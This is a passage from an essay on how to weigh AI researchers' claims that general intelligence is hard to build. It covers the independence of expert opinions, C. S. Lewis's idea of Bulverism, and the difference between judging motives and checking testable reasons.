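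A large number of researchers can make up for a bias only if they formed their opinions independently. With strong bias, each researcher who calls the problem hard multiplies the odds that it is hard in itself by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Ten independent researchers would raise even odds to 3.2 to 1, or about 76%. Researchers who learned from the same teachers and lived through the same disappointments may together provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

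### Motives and reasons

A more basic objection is that guessing at people's motives is a poor substitute for examining their reasons. The writer C. S. Lewis made fun of people who assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight on to explain how he came to be so silly. He called the habit Bulverism, after an imaginary boy who learned it by listening to his mother argue with his father. Such explanations can go on forever because everyone has motives, including believers in the self-regard argument, who may enjoy thinking that the experts are vain.

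Motives do matter when there is no other evidence. If an estate agent says a house has no damp, and the buyer can't get inside, she is right to remember that the agent wants to sell it. But if there is a surveyor's report, she should read it, even if the surveyor is the agent's cousin, because she can check his measurements herself.

Much of what researchers say about difficulty is like the agent's remark. When one of them calls general intelligence the hardest problem in science, he gives no reasons that anyone could examine, so it is fair to discount his opinion a little. But when he says that language models can't keep learning while people use them, anyone with a model can test whether it retains in March what a customer taught it in February, and the researcher's pride in his own mind doesn't affect the result.
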